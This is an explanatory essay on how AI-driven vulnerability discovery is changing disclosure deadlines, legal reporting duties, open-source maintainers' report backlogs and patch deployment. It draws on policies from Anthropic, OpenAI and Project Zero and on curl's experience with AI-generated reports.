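Two people who use similar models on the same code will often find the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a recent example from the initiative of that name. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, and another firm, Wiz, independently made the same discovery and reported it. Maintainers and security companies spent two months preparing the fixes, and companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections before the details became public.

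One case doesn't establish a rate, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Anthropic hasn't published a figure, though it has reported thousands of flaws and could presumably count how many of them others had also found.

Attackers also learn about flaws from patches, which was already a problem before AI. Mandiant reported in 2024 that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Anthropic's 31-minute test on Windows suggests that models shorten this time further. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that no time passes between patch and exploitation.

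A laboratory test measures what an attacker could do, and an average over real attacks covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so neither measures how long it typically takes attackers to exploit a flaw. Both still give a hospital good reason to install patches sooner. The hospital can't install every patch on the first day, and Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends starting with CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It suggests ranking the rest by EPSS, a daily estimate of each flaw's chance of being exploited in the next 30 days.

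Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how soon to publish a vulnerability's technical details, given how fast attackers work. Anthropic still generally withholds them for 30 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. Project Zero used to do the same, but Silvanovich argues that the wait creates a false sense of secrecy because attackers can get the details from the patch itself.

Project Zero's new rule doesn't follow very neatly from that argument. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 10, Project Zero now withholds the details until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Under the old rule, it would have published on day 40. If a vendor releases its patch on day 89, its customers have one day to install it before Project Zero publishes the details. Silvanovich says the date is fixed because Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to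 find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

A skilled group with a good model can work from the patch, so the details probably make little difference to it. They could save a less skilled attacker some effort, but they also help defenders check whether the patch works and whether anyone has already used the flaw against them. Anthropic's delay is therefore most useful for software that takes weeks to update.

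### Shorter or longer deadlines

The best argument for a shorter deadline is that attackers may find the flaw while its finder waits. Anthropic adds that models can help maintainers write patches, so repairs should take less time. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to eventually make new code much harder to exploit, but warns of a period of high risk while companies repair their existing software.

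A disclosure deadline only helps if maintainers can meet it. Vendors told Project Zero that abruptly shortening its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that it could lead vendors to prioritize Project Zero's reports over more serious ones from other people, and that a vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

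A simple calculation shows the effect of missed deadlines. Suppose finders report 100 flaws and publish any that are still unpatched at the deadline. Maintainers fix 95 on the last day of a 90-day deadline, but only 70 on the last day of a 30-day deadline. Attackers learn about every flaw that is published unpatched, and each month they also discover a fixed share of the flaws that are still secret. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws attackers know about before there is a patch.

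| | Attackers discover 2% a month | Attackers discover 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day deadline | 11 | 51 |
| 30-day deadline | 31 | 44 |

The top left figure, for example, is 95 × (1 − 0.98³) + 5. When attackers rarely rediscover flaws, the shorter deadline does less harm than the longer one only if maintainers miss it for fewer than about 9 flaws in 100. That threshold rises to about 39 in 100 when attackers rediscover a fifth of the flaws every month.

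Anthropic is probably right that the rate of rediscovery has risen, but volunteers could easily miss more than 39 in 100 deadlines. By 2 November Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, though some of those reports were recent. It is odd that Anthropic, which reports mostly to open-source projects, will move straight to a 30-day limit for serious flaws in January, while Project Zero, which often reports to companies as large as Apple, will take until 2028. Anthropic supplies a patch where it can and agrees a pace before sending many reports to one project, which should help. It would be useful to know how many maintainers meet the 45-day limit before applying the 30-day one.

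The calculation assumes that attackers can use an unpatched flaw as soon as it is published. In 2019 Project Zero argued that publishing a few such flaws made little difference, because turning a report into a working attack took a lot of skill and money. That argument was good then, but it is much weaker now that a model can do much of the work. AI therefore makes it more dangerous to miss a deadline, as well as to set a long one. However, the calculation leaves out users who protect themselves once they know about a flaw, and counting them would favour publication.

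The two teams also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws. Silvanovich replies that severity doesn't change how likely an attacker is to find a flaw, only how much harm follows. AI may be shifting the mix towards serious flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing the types of flaws people discover, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, summarises its finding that AI-discovered flaws more often let an attacker run code remotely. Silvanovich's argument is stronger. A serious flaw does more damage whether an attacker finds it in secret or the finder publishes it without a patch, so severity alone doesn't favour a shorter or longer deadline. How quickly the maintainer can repair the software and get the repair to users matters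 more.

Both policies allow for slow repairs. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Project Zero has made exceptions five times in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

### A silent maintainer and a second finder

Suppose that the hospital engineer has found the missing check in the clinics' booking program, and the volunteer who maintains the program doesn't answer.

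| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer reports the flaw privately, attaches a suggested patch and says she will publish on day 90. |
| 7 | She tries the project's private reporting form and asks another contributor for a security contact, without describing the flaw. |
| 15 | She sends the report to her national CERT, which starts looking for someone who has the right to change the program. |
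| 40 | A tester in another country reports the same flaw to the CERT. He found it with an open-weight model and wants to publish within a week. |
| 42 | The CERT introduces the two finders, with their permission. They agree to publish an advisory on day 60 and the technical details on day 90. |
| 45 | A numbering authority reserves one CVE number. A company that runs the program for several clinics tests the patch, and Health-ISAC privately tells its members how to switch off the faulty page. |
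| 60 | The CERT publishes the advisory, with the workaround and a link to a repaired copy of the program. |
| 90 | The finders publish the technical details. |

The tester's report on day 40 doesn't show that anyone is attacking clinics, so it wouldn't trigger a seven-day deadline. But two people have found the flaw independently within 40 days, so a thief may well have found it too. Under the engineer's original plan, most clinics would remain unaware for another 50 days, but if the tester published at once, attackers would learn about the flaw before most clinics had a workaround. Waiting until day 60 gives the CERT time to prepare a workaround and test the patch.

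The two finders might not agree so easily. If the tester refused to wait, the CERT should publish the workaround on the same day as his report. If a clinic discovered that someone had already used the flaw to steal records, everyone should move to the seven-day timetable. The engineer should also ask early on whether the program's licence lets others distribute a repaired copy. Open-source licences do, and this may be the only way to release a patch when the maintainer has disappeared.

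The developers' policies would lead to quite different publication dates. If Anthropic reported this flaw in January 2027 and rated it high severity, it would aim to contact a coordinator on day 15 and publish on day 30, before the second finder appeared. Project Zero's current rule would keep the details private until day 90. If the tester published first, Project Zero's policy is to release them immediately, though Silvanovich's announcement leaves this to the team's discretion. OpenAI could publish whenever it decided that the maintainer wouldn't respond.

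### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Developers choose their own disclosure policies, but some manufacturers now have a legal duty to report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software sold there. The Act's reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027.

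When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a patch or another remedy. The reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. In exceptional cases the national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, for example while the manufacturer finishes a patch.

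These duties cover only flaws that attackers are already using. The Act doesn't require an AI developer to report a new flaw it finds in somebody else's program, and the manufacturer has to tell ENISA only if somebody exploits the flaw. This keeps most unpatched flaws out of a central European database.

The law will still affect AI developers that share threat intelligence. If a developer sends a manufacturer reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw in its product, the manufacturer's 24 hours begin. Evidence that an attacker only plans to use an exploit, as in the case Google described in May, probably wouldn't be enough. The developer should therefore make clear which kind of evidence it has.

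The volunteer who maintains the booking program has no such duty if he doesn't supply it commercially, but a company that built the program into a product it sells would have one. The Act doesn't cover medical devices that fall under the EU's separate medical device rules, so a hospital can't rely on it for warnings about its infusion pumps.

### The US vulnerability clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June set up a US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. None of the three written policies mentions the clearinghouse. OpenAI's policy already allows the company to report flaws to CISA and similar bodies without the maintainer's consent, so OpenAI could send reports to a clearinghouse without changing its rules.

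A clearinghouse could do the most good by matching reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each have reported the same flaw with a different deadline, and they may not find out if the maintainer, who may be the only person who knows, doesn't respond. In the booking program's case, the two finders learned about each other only because they happened to contact the same CERT. A clearinghouse that received every developer's reports could spot the match on the first day and propose a single deadline. It could also publish how often different finders report the same flaw, which would settle much of the argument about deadlines.

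A government clearinghouse's list of unpatched flaws would attract thieves, and the government's own intelligence agencies might want to use it too. Foreign maintainers might reasonably object if an American developer told the US government about a flaw before telling them. Developers can reduce these risks by reporting to the maintainer first and sending the clearinghouse only what it needs to match reports, such as the name of the program, the part of the code and the date of the report. The clearinghouse could ask for more detail when two reports seem to match or the maintainer doesn't reply.

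## Handling more reports than maintainers can fix

AI models find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629. Some of the others will turn out to be duplicates, harmless bugs or false alarms, but a person has to check each one, and in open source that person is often a volunteer.

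### Where the headline numbers come from

Anthropic tracks its open-source findings on a public dashboard. The table compares the latest figures with those from May, when the company opened the dashboard and published its first progress update on Project Glasswing.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
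| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (from the same group) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sends some reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at their request. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports this way. Outside security firms had reviewed the other 1,862. These firms had confirmed 6,009 findings in all, so Anthropic had apparently not yet reported about 4,000 flaws that a reviewer considered real. Anthropic attributes this gap to limited capacity, though other people will already have reported some of these flaws.

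Press reports often mention "over 10,000" serious flaws. That figure comes from Anthropic's May update and counts high- and critical-severity flaws that about 50 Glasswing partners found, mostly in their own software. Outsiders can't check it, because the partners repair that software privately.

The figure of about 23,000 comes from the same update but covers different software. It is Mythos Preview's own estimate of how many flaws, of any severity, it found in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of these high or critical. People checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

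In October, BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report, put Glasswing's findings from April to July even higher, at over 100,000. The summary gives no severities and no number of confirmed flaws, so the figure is weak evidence of how many serious problems the partners found.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, compared with the 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, traced the difference to how each count defines a fix. VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed. The 629 is the better measure of patches because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

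VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. That rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as real, which is reasonable for judging the model but overstates how useful the reports are. Between September and November, duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600.

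Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws and learned of about 100 patches each month. The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,500 to 4,460. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. But the backlog would have grown quickly even if there were twice as many patches as Anthropic knew of.

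### Repairs are faster when the finder owns the code

Other programmes have published figures too, though they count different things:

| Programme | Findings | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, testing Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| Customers of Claude Security, first three weeks | Not published | Over 2,100 |
| Anthropic's internal systems | Not published | Over 18,000 |
| Athena, a coalition repairing open-source software | Over 20,000 | Over 2,000 patches written |
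| KIberschutz, a small German scanning project | 120 | About 96 |

In the first three rows, the people who found the flaws could change the code themselves. Claude Security's customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that time, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches from its reports to open-source projects. The largest figure, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), covers "security issues", a broad term that probably includes many incorrect settings.

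Companies that own their code can also have more flaws to fix than they can handle. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met in May to discuss Glasswing, as the company struggled to fix flaws in its software fast enough. Banks have told the security company Chainguard that they found vulnerabilities they are not equipped to fix.

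Athena, which Chainguard leads, had written 2,000 patches by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many patches maintainers accepted.

KIberschutz has the highest repair rate for other people's code. Cornelißen, whose site runs the project, attributes this to checking every finding and attaching a reproducible proof. KIberschutz averaged eight reports per program and Anthropic seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain why maintainers fixed a much larger share of KIberschutz's findings. Checking may well explain part of the difference, but KIberschutz covered only 15 programs, and their maintainers may have had more time.

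### Why a count of findings doesn't measure security gained

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner repairs it and users install the repair. Even then, the benefit depends on whether an attacker would have found and used the flaw. SecurityWeek noted that nobody had publicly reported an attack using any of the 188 numbered vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. One more repair to curl may therefore prevent much less harm than a repair to a hospital's login page.

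VulnCheck attributes 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's discoveries and knows of attackers exploiting only two of those flaws, which it considers evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous flaw also counts as never exploited if a maintainer fixes it before any attacker learns of it.

The value of a repair also depends on how many similar flaws remain. Removing 18 of a program's 20 serious flaws makes an attacker's work much harder, but removing 18 of 2,000 has little effect. Duplicate reports give a rough estimate of the total. If one team finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 are the same, the program probably has about 100 (50 × 40 ÷ 20). This method assumes that the teams search independently, and teams using similar models don't, so the true total is likely to be higher. Even so, a rise in duplicates is partly good news, because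 it suggests that the number of easily found flaws is limited.

In May, Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. Anthropic has since published details of many findings. For each of the others, its ledger holds a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. Anyone can use the hash to check later that Anthropic did not alter those details, but not to confirm that the flaw is real or important.

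### How AI reports changed during 2026

At the start of 2026, the main complaint about AI reports was that they were wrong. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, ended the project's paid bug bounty in January because people kept submitting low-quality AI reports. By the spring, the complaint had shifted to the number of relevant findings that maintainers had to handle, which *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports through an interview with Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation.

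Large projects have struggled with the volume of reports. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Poireault that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70.

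Curl's experience is the best documented. In May, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl as confirmed. The maintainers spent hours checking them and accepted one, at low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. His opinion of how models judge severity has not improved much, but he now says made-up reports have practically disappeared and the problem is "high volume, high quality" reports.

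In October the project joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for unreviewed findings. On 5 November it received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A scanner's measured accuracy therefore depends heavily on what counts as a success. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, so the scanner would have scored higher under the old standard.

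Such reports take up maintainers' time even when they are correct. Stenberg complains that AI reports are repetitive and hundreds of lines long. They also tend to describe problems that no user has ever run into, often caused by odd combinations of settings. He is considering withdrawing from OSS Scanner if it keeps finding only trivial flaws. But he rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because some of the flaws are real and leaving them unfixed would endanger curl's users.

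### Reducing the work that each report creates

Validating a report before sending it moves work from the maintainer to the finder. The finder runs the proof of concept on the current version, checks that an attacker could realistically reach the flaw, and discards reports that fail either check. Models have made this easier, and Stenberg says that many AI reports now include a good demonstration of the problem. A demonstration shows that the program misbehaves, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether the misbehaviour helps an attacker.

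Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company can't review its findings fast enough, so it offers the unreviewed ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. This is sensible, since the service would only lengthen an overloaded project's queue.

Removing duplicate reports saves maintainers time on every copy but one. Maintainers can identify duplicates themselves, but they have to do some of the reading first, so they save more time if a coordinator matches the reports before passing them on.

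Ranking lets maintainers handle the most dangerous flaws first, if the severity ratings are right. VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A label that applies to nine findings in ten doesn't help maintainers choose what to fix first. Finders should say who could use the flaw, what they would need and what they would gain, so that a maintainer can check the rating quickly.

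Proposed patches can save the most time because they help with both diagnosis and repair. A useful patch comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and evidence that the rest of the program still works. Curl's maintainers found some of the scanner's patches almost exactly right, but more often they had to work through the long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the bugs in that batch were still unfixed when Stenberg described it.

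Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, keeping the private channel for serious ones. Outsiders can then notice duplicates, question severities and suggest patches. Stenberg accepts that attackers will have a little longer to use minor flaws. The policy suits a famous project with many willing helpers. The volunteer who maintains the clinics' booking program might get no help, and attackers could still read the reports.

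### An illustrative queue

Suppose that a scanner produces 1,000 candidates a month, of which 600 are real flaws, and maintainers can review 200 reports a month.

| | Reports sent | Real flaws reviewed | Monthly growth in backlog | Monthly growth in real flaws waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1,000 | 120 | 800 | 480 |
| Validated first | 600 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Validated, with tested patches that triple the review rate | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

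Validation halves the growth of the backlog but slows the growth in real flaws waiting by only 17%, because it mostly removes wasted effort. To stop the queue from growing, tested patches would have to triple the number of reports maintainers can handle, for example by cutting the time per report from three hours to one. Curl's experience suggests that current patches don't save that much time.

Ranking can help even while the queue keeps growing. If 100 of the 600 real flaws are serious and the scanner labels them correctly, maintainers can deal with all 100 each month and leave minor flaws waiting. If the scanner instead labels 549 of the 600 as serious (Claude's 91.5%), maintainers who pick 200 of those at random will reach only about 36 of the 100 serious flaws.

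The example leaves out a lot. It counts a report as fixed once someone has reviewed it, although a maintainer who accepts a report may still have days of work to do. It also assumes somebody can validate 1,000 candidates a month. Anthropic has had people check only about a sixth of its findings, so validation can create a second backlog. Real reports also arrive unevenly, and a company's spare engineers can't easily help a volunteer whose code they have never seen.

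Repairs reduce the number of flaws that can be found, while new code and better models increase it. Maintainers' capacity to fix them will also change, since tired people work more slowly and some give up. Stenberg wrote in October that curl's main maintainers felt strained and overloaded.

### Funding and coalitions

In August Anthropic announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, which will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants. No count of the repairs these grants have paid for seems to be public yet.

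The $35 million is in Claude credits, which only pay for computing. Credits can be used to produce more patches and tests, but they can't pay a volunteer to take time off work to review them. If the credits went mostly to more scanning, they could make the backlog worse. Anthropic's earlier cash donations of $4 million were much smaller but more flexible, and would be enough to employ 40 engineers for a year at $100,000 each.

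OpenAI's promised $1 billion in subsidised access is far larger, but it also covers hospitals, utilities and other defenders, and it isn't clear how much will reach maintainers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative addresses open source more directly, though the two months of work on the PHP flaw show how much people may still have to do after a model finds one.

The Linux Foundation's Akrites effort tries to share that work among companies that depend on the same software. Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its backers. The plan includes a joint response team and a standard disclosure process. Akrites was due to begin accepting reports in September, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). It doesn't seem to have published any results.

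In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build the US government's vulnerability clearinghouse. Reports will arrive through VINCE, an existing system run by Carnegie Mellon University. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work. It quotes a critic, Stamos, who would rather restore staff to CISA than build something new. His objection has some force, because CISA already had relationships with software makers, and someone still has to fix the flaws that are reported to a new office.

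Companies and foundations announced at least five such efforts within about two months, including Athena and Red Hat's Lightwell. If they don't share their lists, a maintainer could get reports of the same flaw from several of them. Athena promises to remove duplicates and send reports in batches, which should help, but only with reports that pass through it.

### From a released patch to an installed one

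Anthropic's figure of 629 covers patches that maintainers have released, and the company warns that many users may not have installed them. Curl, for example, has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in medical devices. For a fix to reach a device in a hospital, curl's maintainers have to publish a new version, the manufacturer has to add that version to the device's software, and the hospital has to install the update.

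A repair can get stuck at the first of these steps. Developers often fix a flaw in the main branch, the copy of the code they are currently working on, but not in the released versions that people use, which leaves users unprotected and gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses Nisimi's research on these "backport gaps", which used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Attackers can look for them too, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy wants projects to release fixes faster for this reason.

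Projects can shorten this step by releasing sooner. In October, curl released version 8.23.0 a few weeks early because of one significant flaw. The release also fixed 21 less serious ones (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Combining the fixes meant that users had to install one update instead of several.

Nobody seems to have published how long users take to install patches for flaws that AI found, but an example shows where delays could occur. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. Suppose the patch then waits 28 days for the next release, 14 days for the device's manufacturer and 15 days for the hospital's monthly maintenance slot, for a total of 71 days. A model that wrote the patch in one day would cut the total to 58 days. If the patch still took two weeks to write, but was released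 after two days and the hospital installed it within four, the total would fall to 34 days.

Hospitals will also have more patches to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing for some time. If maintainers clear their queues faster, part of the backlog will move to hospital IT departments, which have to test each update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

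Anthropic advises software makers to make updates easy to install and keep reminding customers who run old versions. It tells defenders to shorten their testing and to use protections that don't depend on any single patch, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. If the hospital can't update a scanner or infusion pump, the engineer can restrict which machines may connect to it. She can also record when each important patch came out, when her supplier delivered it and when her team installed it, so the hospital knows whether to press the supplier or hire another technician.
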